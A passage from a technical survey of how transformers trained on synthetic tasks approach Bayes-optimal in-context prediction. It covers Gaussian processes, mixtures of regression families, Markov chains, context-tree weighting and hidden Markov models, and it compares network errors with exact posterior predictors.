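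The second experiment changed the prior. Each training sequence came from one of ten families, chosen with equal probability, and family $M$ contained the frequencies from 1 to $M$. Frequency 1 therefore occurred in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one. On short prompts the network now clearly favored low frequencies, and with enough examples it recovered the correct frequencies.

The Bayes-optimal predictor should show the same preference. It averages the families' posterior means, weighted by each family's posterior probability. If the outputs have the same variance in every family, all ten are still equally probable after one example. The average amplitude is then about 0.20 $y_1$ at frequency 1 and 0.009 $y_1$ at frequency 10, a ratio of 22. The preference for simple functions follows from how often each frequency appears in training, so it doesn't have to be built into the architecture.

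To check this, Panwar and colleagues reversed the prior's bias toward low frequencies. All five of their families contained frequency 5, but only one contained frequency 1. The trained network strongly favored the high frequencies on short prompts.

The experiment supports their view that the bias of the predictions comes from the training distribution. However, the network trained on the high-frequency mixture converged much more slowly, and it failed to learn the task at all when the mixture had ten frequencies instead of five, while the low-frequency mixture caused no such trouble at ten. The training distribution can therefore determine which functions a trained network favors, but the architecture and optimizer still make some distributions harder to learn than others.

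The evidence for the mixtures is also less exact than for the single family. The network's error lay between the errors of two least-squares predictors, one using all ten frequencies and the other given the correct highest frequency, which the network doesn't know. Neither predictor is Bayes-optimal for the mixture, so the experiment confirms the direction of the preference but doesn't measure the gap to Bayes.

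### Gaussian processes

Under a Gaussian-process prior, a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, here with mean zero, and the kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, which makes values at nearby inputs similar. A larger length-scale $\ell$ keeps values similar over greater distances.

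Let $Y$ be the vector of outputs in the prompt, $G$ the matrix of kernel values between the prompt's inputs, $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and the query $x$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The posterior predictive is Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\mu=k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Y,\qquad v=\kappa(x,x)+\sigma^2-k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x.$$

With the kernel $\tau^2\,x\cdot x'$, these formulas reduce to ridge regression. The single-family Fourier prior is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel $1+\sum_n\cos(n\pi(x-x')/5)$.

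For example, with an RBF kernel with $\ell=0.8$, a noise variance of 0.2 and one example with output 1, a query 0.8 away from the example has a kernel value of 0.61, a predictive mean of 0.51 and a variance of 0.89. Far from the example, the mean returns to 0 and the variance to 1.2, their values under the prior.

In 2021, Müller and colleagues used these formulas to compute exact answers, which their network nearly reproduced. They also trained networks on Bayesian neural networks, which are priors over functions defined by putting a distribution on a neural network's weights. The network approximated the posterior predictive orders of magnitude faster than NUTS or a variational method, but no closed formula exists for it, so the network could be compared only with other approximations.

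*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) describes how attention layers could compute the exact answer. Finding the mean and variance requires solving a linear system with the matrix $G+\sigma^2I$. The construction uses Richardson iteration, which starts from zero and repeatedly adds a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the two sides of the equation. With one example, $G=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.2$, the correct factor on the output is 1/1.2, or 0.833. A step size of 0.5 gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.78 after one, two and three steps, so each step removes 60 percent of the error. Each attention layer after the first carries out one step for the mean and one for the variance. A small final network then turns the mean and variance into probabilities for a row of bins.

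Kang and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist and bound the resulting error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One part of the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and another in proportion to one over the number of bins. The rest comes from the final network and from outputs outside the range of the bins. They also prove that, for the RBF kernel, a depth roughly proportional to the number of examples is enough for a fixed accuracy. As they acknowledge, the proofs don't imply that training finds these weights.

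Their experiments address part of that question. They used length-scale 0.8, noise variance 0.2 and Gaussian inputs, and trained for up to 100,000 steps on batches of 128. With two input dimensions and 64 to 128 examples, the model's distance from the exact posterior predictive fell steadily as depth increased from 2 to 32 layers and the number of bins from 16 to 256. Bayesian linear regression in five dimensions showed the same pattern.

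The networks trained on prompts of 64 to 256 examples with 16 input dimensions, and calibration was measured by how often the true output fell inside the network's 90 percent interval. At 256 examples, the share was 89.0 percent for 8 layers, 90.1 for 16 and 90.5 for 32. At 1,024 examples, four times the longest training prompt, it was 84.8, 87.7 and 89.7 percent. The 32-layer network stayed well calibrated with far more examples than layers, so a trained network needs much less depth than the proof uses to reach this level of calibration. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a predictor that ignored the prompt and always reported the prior's 90 percent interval would also reach 90 percent, so the distance to the exact distribution matters more.

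These networks also had much of the solution built in. The attention layers compared inputs using the RBF kernel itself, most of the weights were fixed at zero to preserve the construction's structure, and the final stage used the known formula for a Gaussian. The experiments show that gradient descent can find good settings within this design, but they are weaker evidence about a standard transformer, which has to learn the kernel and the shape of the output distribution from data. The 2021 comparison is more direct evidence on that point.

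The fixed Gaussian shape probably explains a small error in another experiment by Kang and colleagues. They drew the length-scale and the noise level at random from nine combinations, so the exact posterior predictive was a mixture of nine Gaussians. With 256 examples and 32 layers, the network's 50 percent intervals contained 59 percent of the outputs, and its 95 percent intervals contained 94.2 percent. A mixture of Gaussians with different variances has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian of the same variance, so a network that can only output a single Gaussian would cover too much at 50 percent and slightly too little at 95 percent.

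## How do transformers predict when task families are mixed?

The ten Fourier families and the nine Gaussian processes in the previous experiments are both mixtures. For each training sequence, the program picks a family at random and then draws a task from that family's prior. The prompt doesn't include the family's name, so the best prediction must account for uncertainty about both the family and the task.

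### The mixture rule

Suppose that family $k$ supplies a share $\alpha_k$ of the training sequences. If every sequence came from that family, the Bayes-optimal prediction under squared loss would be the family's own posterior mean, $m_k(D)$. When the family is unknown, the optimal prediction is an average of these means, weighted by the posterior probability $\beta_k$ of each family:

$$\hat y(D)=\sum_k \beta_k\,m_k(D),\qquad \beta_k=\frac{\alpha_k\,p(D\mid k)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,p(D\mid j)}.$$

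The factor $p(D\mid k)$ is the family's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the prompt averaged over all the tasks in the family:

$$p(D\mid k)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p_k(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

If every family uses the same distribution of inputs, only the outputs affect the weights. The two-coin prior is the smallest case, where each coin is a family with a single task. After three ones and a zero, the weights are 16/17 and 1/17.

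Panwar and colleagues tested the rule on a mixture of two linear families with ten weights and no noise. The first weight is +3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the other nine are standard Gaussian in both. Half of the training sequences come from each family.

A prompt might contain one example with output 2, where the first input is 1 and the other nine inputs form a vector of norm 3. The nine Gaussian weights then contribute a random amount with variance 3² = 9 to the output. This amount must be −1 in the +3 family and 5 in the −3 family. The marginal likelihoods are proportional to exp(−1/18) and exp(−25/18), a ratio of about 3.8, so the +3 family has a posterior probability of 0.79. The posterior mean of the first weight is 0.79 × 3 − 0.21 × 3, or about 1.75. No task in the mixture has a first weight of 1.75, but this value minimizes the expected squared error. Least squares, which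 ignores the prior, would give a first weight of 0.2.

Uncertainty about the family disappears quickly. One example typically gives odds of only about 3 to 1 for the correct family, while five give odds of tens of millions to 1. Only prompts with a few examples can therefore show whether a network averages over the two families.

### Two families that differ in one weight

Panwar and colleagues trained their standard 12-layer network on this mixture for 500,000 steps. Its errors almost exactly matched the mixture predictor's at every prompt length, whichever family the prompts came from, and its implied weights were nearly identical to the mixture predictor's. The first implied weight started near 0 on an empty prompt and moved to +3 or −3 as examples were added.

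For comparison, the tests included a predictor that assumes the wrong family. Its error grew as the prompt got longer, because it has to attribute the effect of the first weight to the other nine. Once the prompt held ten examples, the equations determined the weights completely, and the errors of the network, the mixture predictor and least squares were all close to zero.

A second test used prompts in which the first input was always zero. The outputs then carry no information about the first weight, so the family probabilities should stay at their starting values however many examples the prompt contains. The network's first implied weight did stay near 0. Another network was trained on a mixture in which two thirds of the sequences came from the +3 family. For this mixture, the rule gives a first weight of 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1, and the network's first implied weight was about 1 on both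 empty and uninformative prompts. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions reflect the families' shares in training, since the prompts could not have supplied the value.

### Mixtures of fixed weight vectors

Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, studied families that contain only one task each. Their prior was a list of 5 or 20 weight vectors in 20 dimensions, all equally likely and all of length √20. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the posterior probability of vector $w_j$ after $n$ examples is

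$$p_j=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n(w_j\cdot x_i-y_i)^2\big)}{\sum_\ell\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n(w_\ell\cdot x_i-y_i)^2\big)},$$

and the Bayes-optimal prediction for a query $x$ is $\sum_j p_j\,w_j\cdot x$.

They proved by construction that a transformer can compute this formula exactly. The constructed network's weights store the list of vectors. The network first computes the error $w_j\cdot x_i-y_i$ of every vector on every example, along with each vector's prediction for the query. It then squares the errors, adds them up over the examples and multiplies the sums by $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. A softmax, the function that attention layers use to turn scores into positive weights that sum to one, converts the results into the probabilities $p_j$. The network then multiplies each vector's prediction by its probability and adds the products. For a list of $m$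 vectors in $d$ dimensions, the construction needs a width of $2d+4m+2$, which is 122 for the larger mixture. The trained networks had 12 layers, eight attention heads and a width of 256, so they were large enough to implement it, but the proof does not show that training finds this solution.

With a noise variance of 1, the trained networks' errors were equal or nearly equal to those of the exact posterior mean on prompts of up to 60 examples, and much lower than those of least squares. Without noise, the networks may have been accurate in absolute terms, but they were not close to the best achievable error. A single noise-free example identifies the weight vector, so the posterior mean's error is essentially zero. Pathak and colleagues left the posterior mean out of their noise-free plots because its error was several orders of magnitude below that of the networks and of least squares.

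They also limited training to between 15,000 and 60,000 distinct sequences. The transformers then performed nearly as well as two methods designed for such mixtures, both of which first estimate the weight vectors from the same training data and then apply the formula above. The transformers therefore needed little or no extra data, even though their architecture contains no information about the structure of the problem.

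### Selecting a family or averaging over families

Researchers have proposed two explanations for these results. In 2023, Bai and colleagues described what networks do on mixtures as algorithm selection, meaning that a single transformer chooses a suitable method for each prompt and then applies it. They constructed transformers that do this in two ways. In the first, the transformer computes a summary statistic of the prompt before solving the task and uses it to choose, for example, between linear regression and classification. In the second, it fits several ridge regressions with different penalties to some of the examples, measures their errors on the remaining examples, and predicts with one that has a low error.

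Panwar and colleagues replied that a transformer doesn't need a separate step to select the family. The mixture rule combines the family probabilities and the families' predictions in a single formula, so a network that minimizes its training loss will handle mixtures without first recognizing the family.

The two explanations predict different outputs only if selection means using a single family. For the example prompt above, a network that used only the more probable family would give a first weight of 3 instead of 1.75. On a query where the prediction equals the first weight, its expected squared error would be about 7.5, compared with 5.9 for the average. When one family is nearly certain, both approaches give nearly the same predictions, so either explanation is compatible with the success of Bai and colleagues' network at two noise levels.

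The best measurements use prompts that leave the family uncertain and compare predictions on each prompt. A network with an implied first weight of +3 on 79 percent of such prompts and −3 on the rest would have the same average first weight as the mixture predictor, but its implied weights would be far from the mixture predictor's on every prompt. Panwar and colleagues measured the squared distance on individual prompts before averaging, so their close match rules out this kind of guessing. Their result with the two-thirds mixture is also evidence against the network committing to one family, because a network that chose the likelier family would have given a first weight of 3 on uninformative prompts.

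Pathak and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of two methods, the posterior mean and a method that uses only the best-fitting weight vector. They ran both methods with the true weight vectors and with vectors estimated from data. With a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean with the true vectors was closest to the transformer in every setting they simulated.

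Changing the order of the examples is another way to test which method a network uses. The mixture rule gives the same prediction for every order. A network that fitted its candidates to the first part of the prompt and checked them on the rest would usually change its prediction when examples moved between the two parts. Panwar and colleagues tested the effect of order, but their test can't settle the question because it used a single family of tasks.

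These measurements favor averaging as a description of the networks' predictions, but they don't settle how the networks compute the average. The construction by Pathak and colleagues follows the mixture rule exactly, yet it has a separate recognition stage, because it computes the family probabilities in one step and uses them in a later one. The reply by Panwar and colleagues therefore shows that the rule doesn't require such a stage, but not that trained networks lack one. To find out, researchers would have to look for the family probability in a network's internal activations, change it, and check whether the predictions move between the families' answers as the rule predicts.

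### When training fails to learn the mixture

Panwar and colleagues also mixed families for which they had no exact Bayes-optimal reference, and compared the trained networks with networks trained on a single family. A network trained on both dense and sparse linear tasks came close to the network trained only on dense tasks when given dense prompts, and to the one trained only on sparse tasks when given sparse prompts. Mixing dense tasks with decision trees, or decision trees with small neural networks, gave similar results.

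A network trained on a mix of dense, sparse and sign-vector tasks did slightly worse on sparse and sign-vector tasks than networks trained on a single family, but it caught up before the prompt reached 20 examples. Panwar and colleagues consider this delay consistent with the mixture rule, because the family probabilities take some examples to settle. Without noise, however, one example identifies a sign-vector task and four identify a sparse one, so uncertainty about the family cannot explain a longer delay.

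The first attempt at mixing dense and sparse tasks failed because the network used least squares on both kinds of prompt. Dense tasks had an output variance of 20 and sparse tasks a variance of 3, so dense tasks dominated the squared loss. The network learned both families when sparse tasks made up 87 percent of the sequences, which made the two families contribute almost equally to the total variance (0.87 × 3 and 0.13 × 20 are both about 2.6). Using equal numbers of dense and sparse sequences also worked when the experimenters rescaled the weights to give both families an output variance of 1.

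Training time mattered too. Without the usual gradual start on easier tasks, the network trained on 87 percent sparse tasks still used least squares on both families at 500,000 steps. By step 800,000, its error on sparse prompts had dropped sharply and it had learned to solve both. An experimenter who stopped at the usual 500,000 steps could have concluded that the architecture couldn't learn the mixture.

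Another apparent failure is probably correct behavior. A network trained on dense and sign-vector tasks, without rescaling, solved both. When Panwar and colleagues rescaled the outputs of the test prompts to a variance of 1, the network used least squares even on the sign-vector prompts. They attributed this to a lack of robustness, but rescaled sign vectors have entries of about ±0.22, which never occur in the sign-vector tasks used in training. Under the training prior, such a prompt could only have come from a dense task, so least squares is the Bayes-optimal prediction for it.

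### Why the mixture rule prefers simpler families

A flexible family can fit many prompts, so it assigns a fairly low probability to each. A simple family concentrates its probability on fewer prompts, and if one of these occurs, the simple family usually has the higher marginal likelihood. The mixture rule therefore favors simple families without an explicit penalty for complexity, an effect called the Bayesian Occam's razor.

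In a simple family, only the first of two weights varies, with a standard Gaussian prior. In a complex family, both weights vary, each with that prior. The prompt holds one noise-free example with input (1, 1) and output 0.5, which both families can fit exactly. The output has a variance of 1 under the simple family and 2 under the complex one, so the corresponding densities at 0.5 are 0.35 and 0.27. If the two families are equally common, the simple family has a posterior probability of 0.57. If the output were 3, this probability would be only 0.13, because a single weight rarely produces such a large output. The preference for simplicity therefore depends on the data, and on short prompts it may be weak or reversed.

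If a second example with input (1, −1) also has an output of 0.5, the second weight must be zero. This is always true in the simple family and has probability zero in the complex one, so the posterior probability of the simple family becomes 1.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, ran this experiment at a larger scale. Their complex tasks had $d$ standard Gaussian weights, with $d$ equal to 10 or 20. In their simple tasks, the second half of the weights were always zero. They trained a network with 12 layers and a width of 256 on noise-free sequences of 39 examples, half from each family. The most informative prompts came from simple tasks and had at least $d/2$ but fewer than $d$ examples. On these, the full least-squares solution and the solution restricted to the first $d/2$ weights both fit the prompt perfectly but make different predictions. The network's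 predictions were much closer to those of the restricted solution. On prompts from complex tasks, they were closest to those of the full solution.

Deora and colleagues explain this by estimating, for large $d$, the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, which strongly favors the simple family. In the two-weight example without noise, the argument is more direct because once the prompt holds more than $d/2$ examples, the outputs of a simple task satisfy equations that a complex task would satisfy with probability zero. The exact posterior therefore rules out the complex family for any $d$.

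The complexity penalty is easier to see in their other experiment, which used Markov chains over three tokens. In a chain of order $s$, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last $s$ tokens. The prior made every possible distribution of the next token equally likely, independently for each context. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a long sequence of length $T$, the log marginal likelihood is approximately

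$$\log p(D\mid s)\approx \log \hat p_s(D)-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T,$$

where $\hat p_s(D)$ is the probability of the sequence under the order-$s$ chain that fits it best. For 300 tokens, the second term is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. If the sequence comes from an order-1 chain, the order-3 chain fits it better only by chance, which raises the first term by roughly 24 on average. The approximation overstates the difference at this length, because each of the 27 three-token contexts occurs only about 11 times, but the order-1 family remains the clear favorite. For a sequence that really comes from an order-3 chain, the improvement in fit grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually outweighs the penalty, which grows only with $\log T$.

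After training on equal shares of order-1 and order-3 chains, a six-layer network of width 192 behaved as this calculation suggests. On new order-1 sequences, its predictions were closest to the frequencies with which each token had followed the current one in the prompt. On order-3 sequences, they were closest to the frequencies with which each token had followed the last three. These frequencies only approximate each family's Bayes-optimal predictions, so the experiment shows which family the network favored but doesn't measure its gap from those predictions.

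A control experiment supports the Bayesian explanation. Networks trained only on order-3 chains used three-token frequencies on order-1 sequences too, and networks trained only on complex regression tasks used the full least-squares solution on simple ones. The preference for simple families appeared only when the training data contained them, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

Deora and colleagues also varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10 to 90 percent. The network learned order-1 prediction even when order-1 sequences were rare. As their share grew, the network took longer to learn order-3 prediction and sometimes used order-1 frequencies instead. The mixture rule cannot explain this on long prompts, because a 90 percent share adds only log 9, about 2.2, to the log odds in favor of order 1, and the evidence in a long order-3 sequence easily outweighs that. The more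 likely cause is that the network saw too few order-3 sequences, and doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 helped.

Finally, they looked for the same preference in GPT-4, a large language model. The prompts listed strings of five to seven bits, with labels that fit both copying the first bit and taking the majority of three other bits. Across sets of 50 prompts, GPT-4 mostly followed the first-bit rule when the two rules disagreed on a new string. When the examples fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often. This resembles the behavior of the small networks, but nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal answer for GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 might also favor the first-bit rule simply because it is easier to compute.

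## Do transformers match Bayesian prediction on Markov chains and hidden Markov models?

Deora and colleagues used transition frequencies as a reference for Markov chains, but these only approximate the Bayes-optimal predictions. The exact predictions are almost as easy to compute if every row of the transition matrix has a uniform prior. A row lists the probabilities of each possible next token after a given token, and the uniform prior (a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1) makes every list equally likely.

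### Counts plus one

Suppose the alphabet has $k$ tokens and the current token is $i$. The prompt contains $N_i$ earlier transitions out of $i$, and $c_{ij}$ of them led to token $j$. Given the row's probabilities $p_{i1},\dots,p_{ik}$, these transitions have a likelihood of $\prod_j p_{ij}^{c_{ij}}$. Multiplying by the flat prior gives a Dirichlet posterior with parameters $c_{ij}+1$, and its mean is the Bayes-optimal prediction:

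$$p(j\mid D)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

With two tokens, this is the formula for a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, applied to each row separately. With three tokens a, b and c, suppose b has followed the current token twice and c has followed it once. The rule gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. The raw frequencies are 0, 2/3 and 1/3, so a predictor that used them would have infinite log loss whenever a came next, which happens in one sixth of such cases.

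*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) trains small transformers on such chains, mainly with two or three tokens, using a new transition matrix for every sequence. The counts-plus-one rule is not quite exact in this setup, because the first token is drawn from the chain's long-run distribution. A first token of b is therefore slight evidence that the chain visits b often, which affects the predictions for every row. The difference becomes negligible as the prompt grows.

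The networks' performance approached that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. During training, they first predicted every token with equal probability, then used the overall token frequencies in the prompt, and then switched rapidly to the transition frequencies. Relying on token frequencies seems to have delayed the switch. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that token frequencies were no longer useful, the networks learned faster, even when tested on the original chains.

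They also constructed a two-layer attention network. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. In the second, the current token attends to every position whose copied token matches it and averages the tokens at those positions. The result is the raw frequency $c_{ij}/N_i$, without the added ones. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, suggest how a full transformer could make the correction. The attention on a start token can indicate the number of matches, and the feed-forward layers can learn to convert the frequencies and this number into the exact prediction.

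Each sequence in these experiments came from a new chain. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this setup assumes unlimited data, unlike training on a finite set of chains.

### When the length of the memory varies

In some chains, the number of past tokens that matter depends on what those tokens are. In a binary chain, for example, the next token's probabilities might depend only on the last token if it is a 1, but on the last two if it is a 0. Such a chain has three next-token distributions, for pasts that end in 1, 10 and 00, which a tree can represent with one leaf each. In *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020), every node is either a leaf or has one branch for each symbol, so every sufficiently long past leads to exactly one leaf.

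If the tree is unknown, the Bayes-optimal predictor has to average over all possible trees. With two tokens and a memory of at most five tokens, there are 458,330 of them. Context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, computes the average without listing them. Let $K_s$ be the probability of all the tokens that followed context $s$, averaged over the prior for a single row, and let $as$ be the context that is one token longer. The method works from the longest contexts back to the empty one:

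$$P_s=\tfrac12 K_s+\tfrac12\prod_a P_{as},$$

with $P_s=K_s$ at the maximum length. The two terms stand for the possibilities that the tree stops at $s$ and that it branches further. The value at the empty context is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over all trees, and it takes only 63 nodes to compute here. The ratio of this value with and without a candidate next token gives the prediction. It is Bayes-optimal if the experimenter draws the trees and the rows from the same prior, in which each node shorter than the maximum branches with probability one half.

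*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) used this method as the reference for trained transformers. According to Feder and Urbanke's summary, it found that networks with two or more layers can learn the task in context but single-layer networks fail to. A workshop version, *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context* (2024), gives a construction that imitates context-tree weighting with $D+2$ layers for a maximum memory of $D$ tokens. The trained networks therefore learn the task with fewer layers than the construction uses, as they did for Gaussian processes. Counting is more important here than for chains of fixed order, because the weight on each tree depends on how often its contexts have occurred as well as on the frequencies of the tokens that followed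 them.

### Sources whose contexts share information

When the prior draws each row of the transition matrix independently, the tokens that follow one context give no information about what follows another. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) contrasts this prior with a hierarchical one, which centers the row for a long context on the row for a shorter suffix of that context. In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke built a wider set of priors of this kind and computed the Bayes-optimal predictions for each.

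They report the gap to Bayes and the regret, both in bits because the log loss uses base-2 logarithms. Regret is a predictor's expected extra loss compared with one that knows the task's parameters, so even the Bayes-optimal predictor has some regret.

Most of their networks had two layers (0.5 million parameters), four layers (3.5 million) or eight layers (26 million). The two- and four-layer networks discussed below were trained on 6.4 million sequences, or 19.2 million for the mixture of three families. The eight-layer networks were trained on 25.6 million. Every sequence had newly drawn parameters, and prompts were up to 1,024 tokens long.

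The simplest source was a coin, with bias 0.2 or 0.8 in one training condition and a uniformly distributed bias in the other. Each network had two layers and 117,000 parameters and trained on 1.28 million sequences, with prompts of up to 256 tokens. On sequences from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the network trained on the two-coin prior had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other network over 256 predictions. The difference between the two Bayes-optimal predictors was 2.290 bits, so the network had learned almost exactly as much from the two-coin prior as it could.

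In the other sources, a number $L$ controls how uneven the rows are. For each row, the program draws $L$ vectors uniformly from the set of all probability distributions, multiplies them entry by entry, and rescales the product to sum to one. With $L=0$, every token is equally likely. With $L=1$, the row is a single uniform draw from that set, and larger values of $L$ concentrate the probability on a few tokens.

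**Product source with a known encoding.** Each of the 64 tokens stands for a pair of coordinates with eight possible values each, and the two coordinates follow independent Markov chains. The encoding, which is the table that maps tokens to pairs, is the same in every sequence. A transition out of the pair (3, 5) therefore gives information about every other pair with a 3 in first place or a 5 in second. The two small transition matrices have 112 free probabilities, while an unrestricted chain on 64 tokens has 4,032.

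**Product source with a hidden encoding.** One coordinate has two possible values and the other has eight, which gives 16 tokens. The program draws a new encoding for every sequence, so the predictor has to work out from the transitions which tokens share a coordinate value. The Bayes-optimal predictor sums over 259,459,200 essentially different encodings.

In the **uniform-base source**, the 64 rows of the transition matrix share only the value of $L$, which the program draws from 0 to 8 for each sequence.

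In the **shared-base source**, each sequence also has its own base distribution over the 64 tokens, in which the $r$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. Both $\alpha$ and the ranking of the tokens are unknown. For each row, the program multiplies the base distribution by a vector of the kind described above and rescales the result. All rows share the base distribution, so each observed token helps with predictions in every context.

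### How large are the gaps?

The hidden encoding shows most clearly what a small network can miss. These are the regrets after 1,024 tokens, with two values where there were two training runs.

| Predictor | Regret in bits |
|---|---|
| Transformer, two layers | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayes, ignoring the pair structure | 0.124 |
| Transformer, eight layers | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayes, with the pair structure | 0.038 |

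The two-layer networks did slightly worse than the counts-plus-one rule with 16 tokens, which ignores the pairs, so they showed no benefit from the structure of the source. The eight-layer networks came within 0.0024 and 0.0018 bits of the full Bayes-optimal predictor.

The gap at the end of the sequence leaves out losses on earlier predictions. Over all 1,024 predictions, the Bayes-optimal predictor loses 27.5 bits because it does not know the encoding, close to the maximum possible loss of 27.95 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of encodings). The eight-layer networks lost another 9.6 and 8.5 bits, and the two-layer networks another 108 and 105. The best networks therefore lost about a third more bits than necessary in finding the encoding. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that the networks also differ in size, amount of training and learning-rate schedule, so the comparison does not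 isolate the effect of depth.

The largest reported gap for each 16- or 64-token source, over all tested prompt lengths and settings, is below.

| Source | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| Hidden encoding | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.025 and 0.022 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base | 0.217 and 0.220 | 0.0066 and 0.0052 (eight layers) |
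| Three families mixed | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.0080 and 0.0067 (four layers) |

For the first four sources, the gap usually peaked at prompts of intermediate length. For example, the two-layer network's largest gap with the known encoding came after 32 tokens, and after 1,024 tokens its gap was only 0.004 to 0.009 bits. Feder and Urbanke explain that the optimal prediction stays close to the prior on short prompts and close to a simple frequency on long ones. The function a network has to learn is most complicated between these extremes. A test with only long prompts would have missed most of the difference.

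In the shared-base tests, the exponent was always 1 and $L$ was fixed, but the Bayes-optimal predictor still used the full prior. It need not be optimal for each setting, so some of the measured gaps are slightly negative. The largest shared-base gap for the two-layer networks occurred at $L=0$, where every row equals the base distribution.

### Mixing three families of chains

For the last row of the table, the program drew each sequence with equal probability from the known-encoding, uniform-base or shared-base family. The Bayes-optimal predictor follows the mixture rule. After four tokens, the gaps were 0.020 and 0.019 bits for the two-layer networks and 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits for the four-layer networks.

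This agreement is weak evidence that the networks recognize families, because four tokens from an alphabet of 64 reveal little about the family. Feder and Urbanke calculate that, over the first four predictions, a predictor that isn't told the family loses only 0.176 bits relative to one that is. Fully identifying one of three equally likely families takes 1.585 bits, so nearly 90 percent of the uncertainty about the family remains. Beyond four tokens, their estimates for the Bayes-optimal predictor use only 64 sequences per family, and they do not report paired gaps at these lengths.

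More tokens would not always be enough to identify the family either. When $L$ is positive, the uniform-base and shared-base families can both generate any transition matrix without zeros, so even a predictor that had learned the matrix exactly would sometimes be unsure which family produced it. An optimal network should be unsure too, so long prompts from these two families would be a good test for future work.

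### Tokens that appear for the first time

When the current token has not appeared earlier in the prompt, there are no transitions out of it to count, so the counts-plus-one rule gives every token a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits. The Bayes-optimal predictor makes the same prediction on the uniform-base source, but it does better on the shared-base source because it can estimate the base distribution from transitions out of other tokens.

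With 64 tokens in the prompt and $L=1$, the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss on the shared-base source was 0.799 bits lower than that of uniform prediction, and the transformer's was 0.793 bits lower. Both eight-layer networks stayed within 0.015 bits of the Bayes-optimal predictor at every tested $L$ and prompt length. The two-layer network trained on the uniform-base source predicted almost uniformly, with a loss less than 0.0006 bits above 6 bits.

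Feder and Urbanke also compared the networks with a predictor that uses only how often each token has occurred. With $L=1$ and 64 tokens of the uniform-base source, this predictor lost 0.337 bits compared with the uniform prediction, because it treats chance differences in frequency as informative. With $L=8$ and 64 tokens of the shared-base source, it lost 0.211 bits compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor, while the transformer lost 0.012. Only 57 sequences qualified for the shared-base comparison, and the transformer's figure has a standard error of 0.011. A network that had learned only to favor common tokens would have failed both tests, so the results are good evidence that the networks use other contexts as each prior requires.

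### When is it worth copying?

If token a followed token b earlier in the prompt, a copying predictor raises the probability of a when b appears again. In the shared-base source with $L=0$, tokens are drawn independently from the base distribution, so their order carries no information. With a larger $L$, each row of the transition matrix gives higher probability to different tokens, and copying becomes useful.

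To measure how much a transformer gains from token order, Feder and Urbanke trained matched pairs of four-layer networks. In each pair, one network was trained on normal sequences and the other on the same sequences with every token after the first in random order, which preserves token frequencies but leaves no sequential patterns to copy. The gain is the difference between their losses on normal test sequences. The equivalent for Bayesian prediction is the difference in loss between the Bayes-optimal predictor and one that uses the same prior but treats the tokens after the first as independent draws from the chain's long-run distribution.

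With $L=3$ and 64 tokens in the prompt, the gain was 0.262 bits for Bayesian prediction and 0.263 for the transformer, with standard errors of about 0.03. The transformer's gain grew to 0.91 bits per token after 1,024 tokens.

With $L=0$, both gains were negative, because a predictor that isn't given $L$ must allow for the possibility that the order matters. The sizes agreed less well here, with a loss from considering the order after 32 tokens of 0.031 bits for Bayesian prediction and 0.067 and 0.061 bits for the two pairs of transformers. So although the transformers copied when it was useful, they were slower than Bayesian prediction to stop copying when it wasn't.

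These two tests stay within the training prior. In two other tests, Feder and Urbanke permuted the token labels of a product source or changed its transition matrices partway through a sequence.

### The forward algorithm

In the chains so far, the predictor sees every state. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), it sees only a symbol that each state emits at random. Let $T(s\mid s')$ be the probability of moving from state $s'$ to state $s$, and $E(o\mid s)$ the probability that state $s$ emits symbol $o$. If these parameters are known, the only uncertainty is about the current state. The forward algorithm updates the state probabilities $b_t(s)$ with each new symbol $o_t$:

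$$b_t(s)=\frac{E(o_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s')\,b_{t-1}(s')}{\sum_{r}E(o_t\mid r)\sum_{s'}T(r\mid s')\,b_{t-1}(s')}.$$

At the first symbol, the initial state distribution replaces the sum over $s'$. The posterior predictive for the next symbol is

$$p(o\mid o_1,\dots,o_t)=\sum_{s,s'}b_t(s)\,T(s'\mid s)\,E(o\mid s').$$

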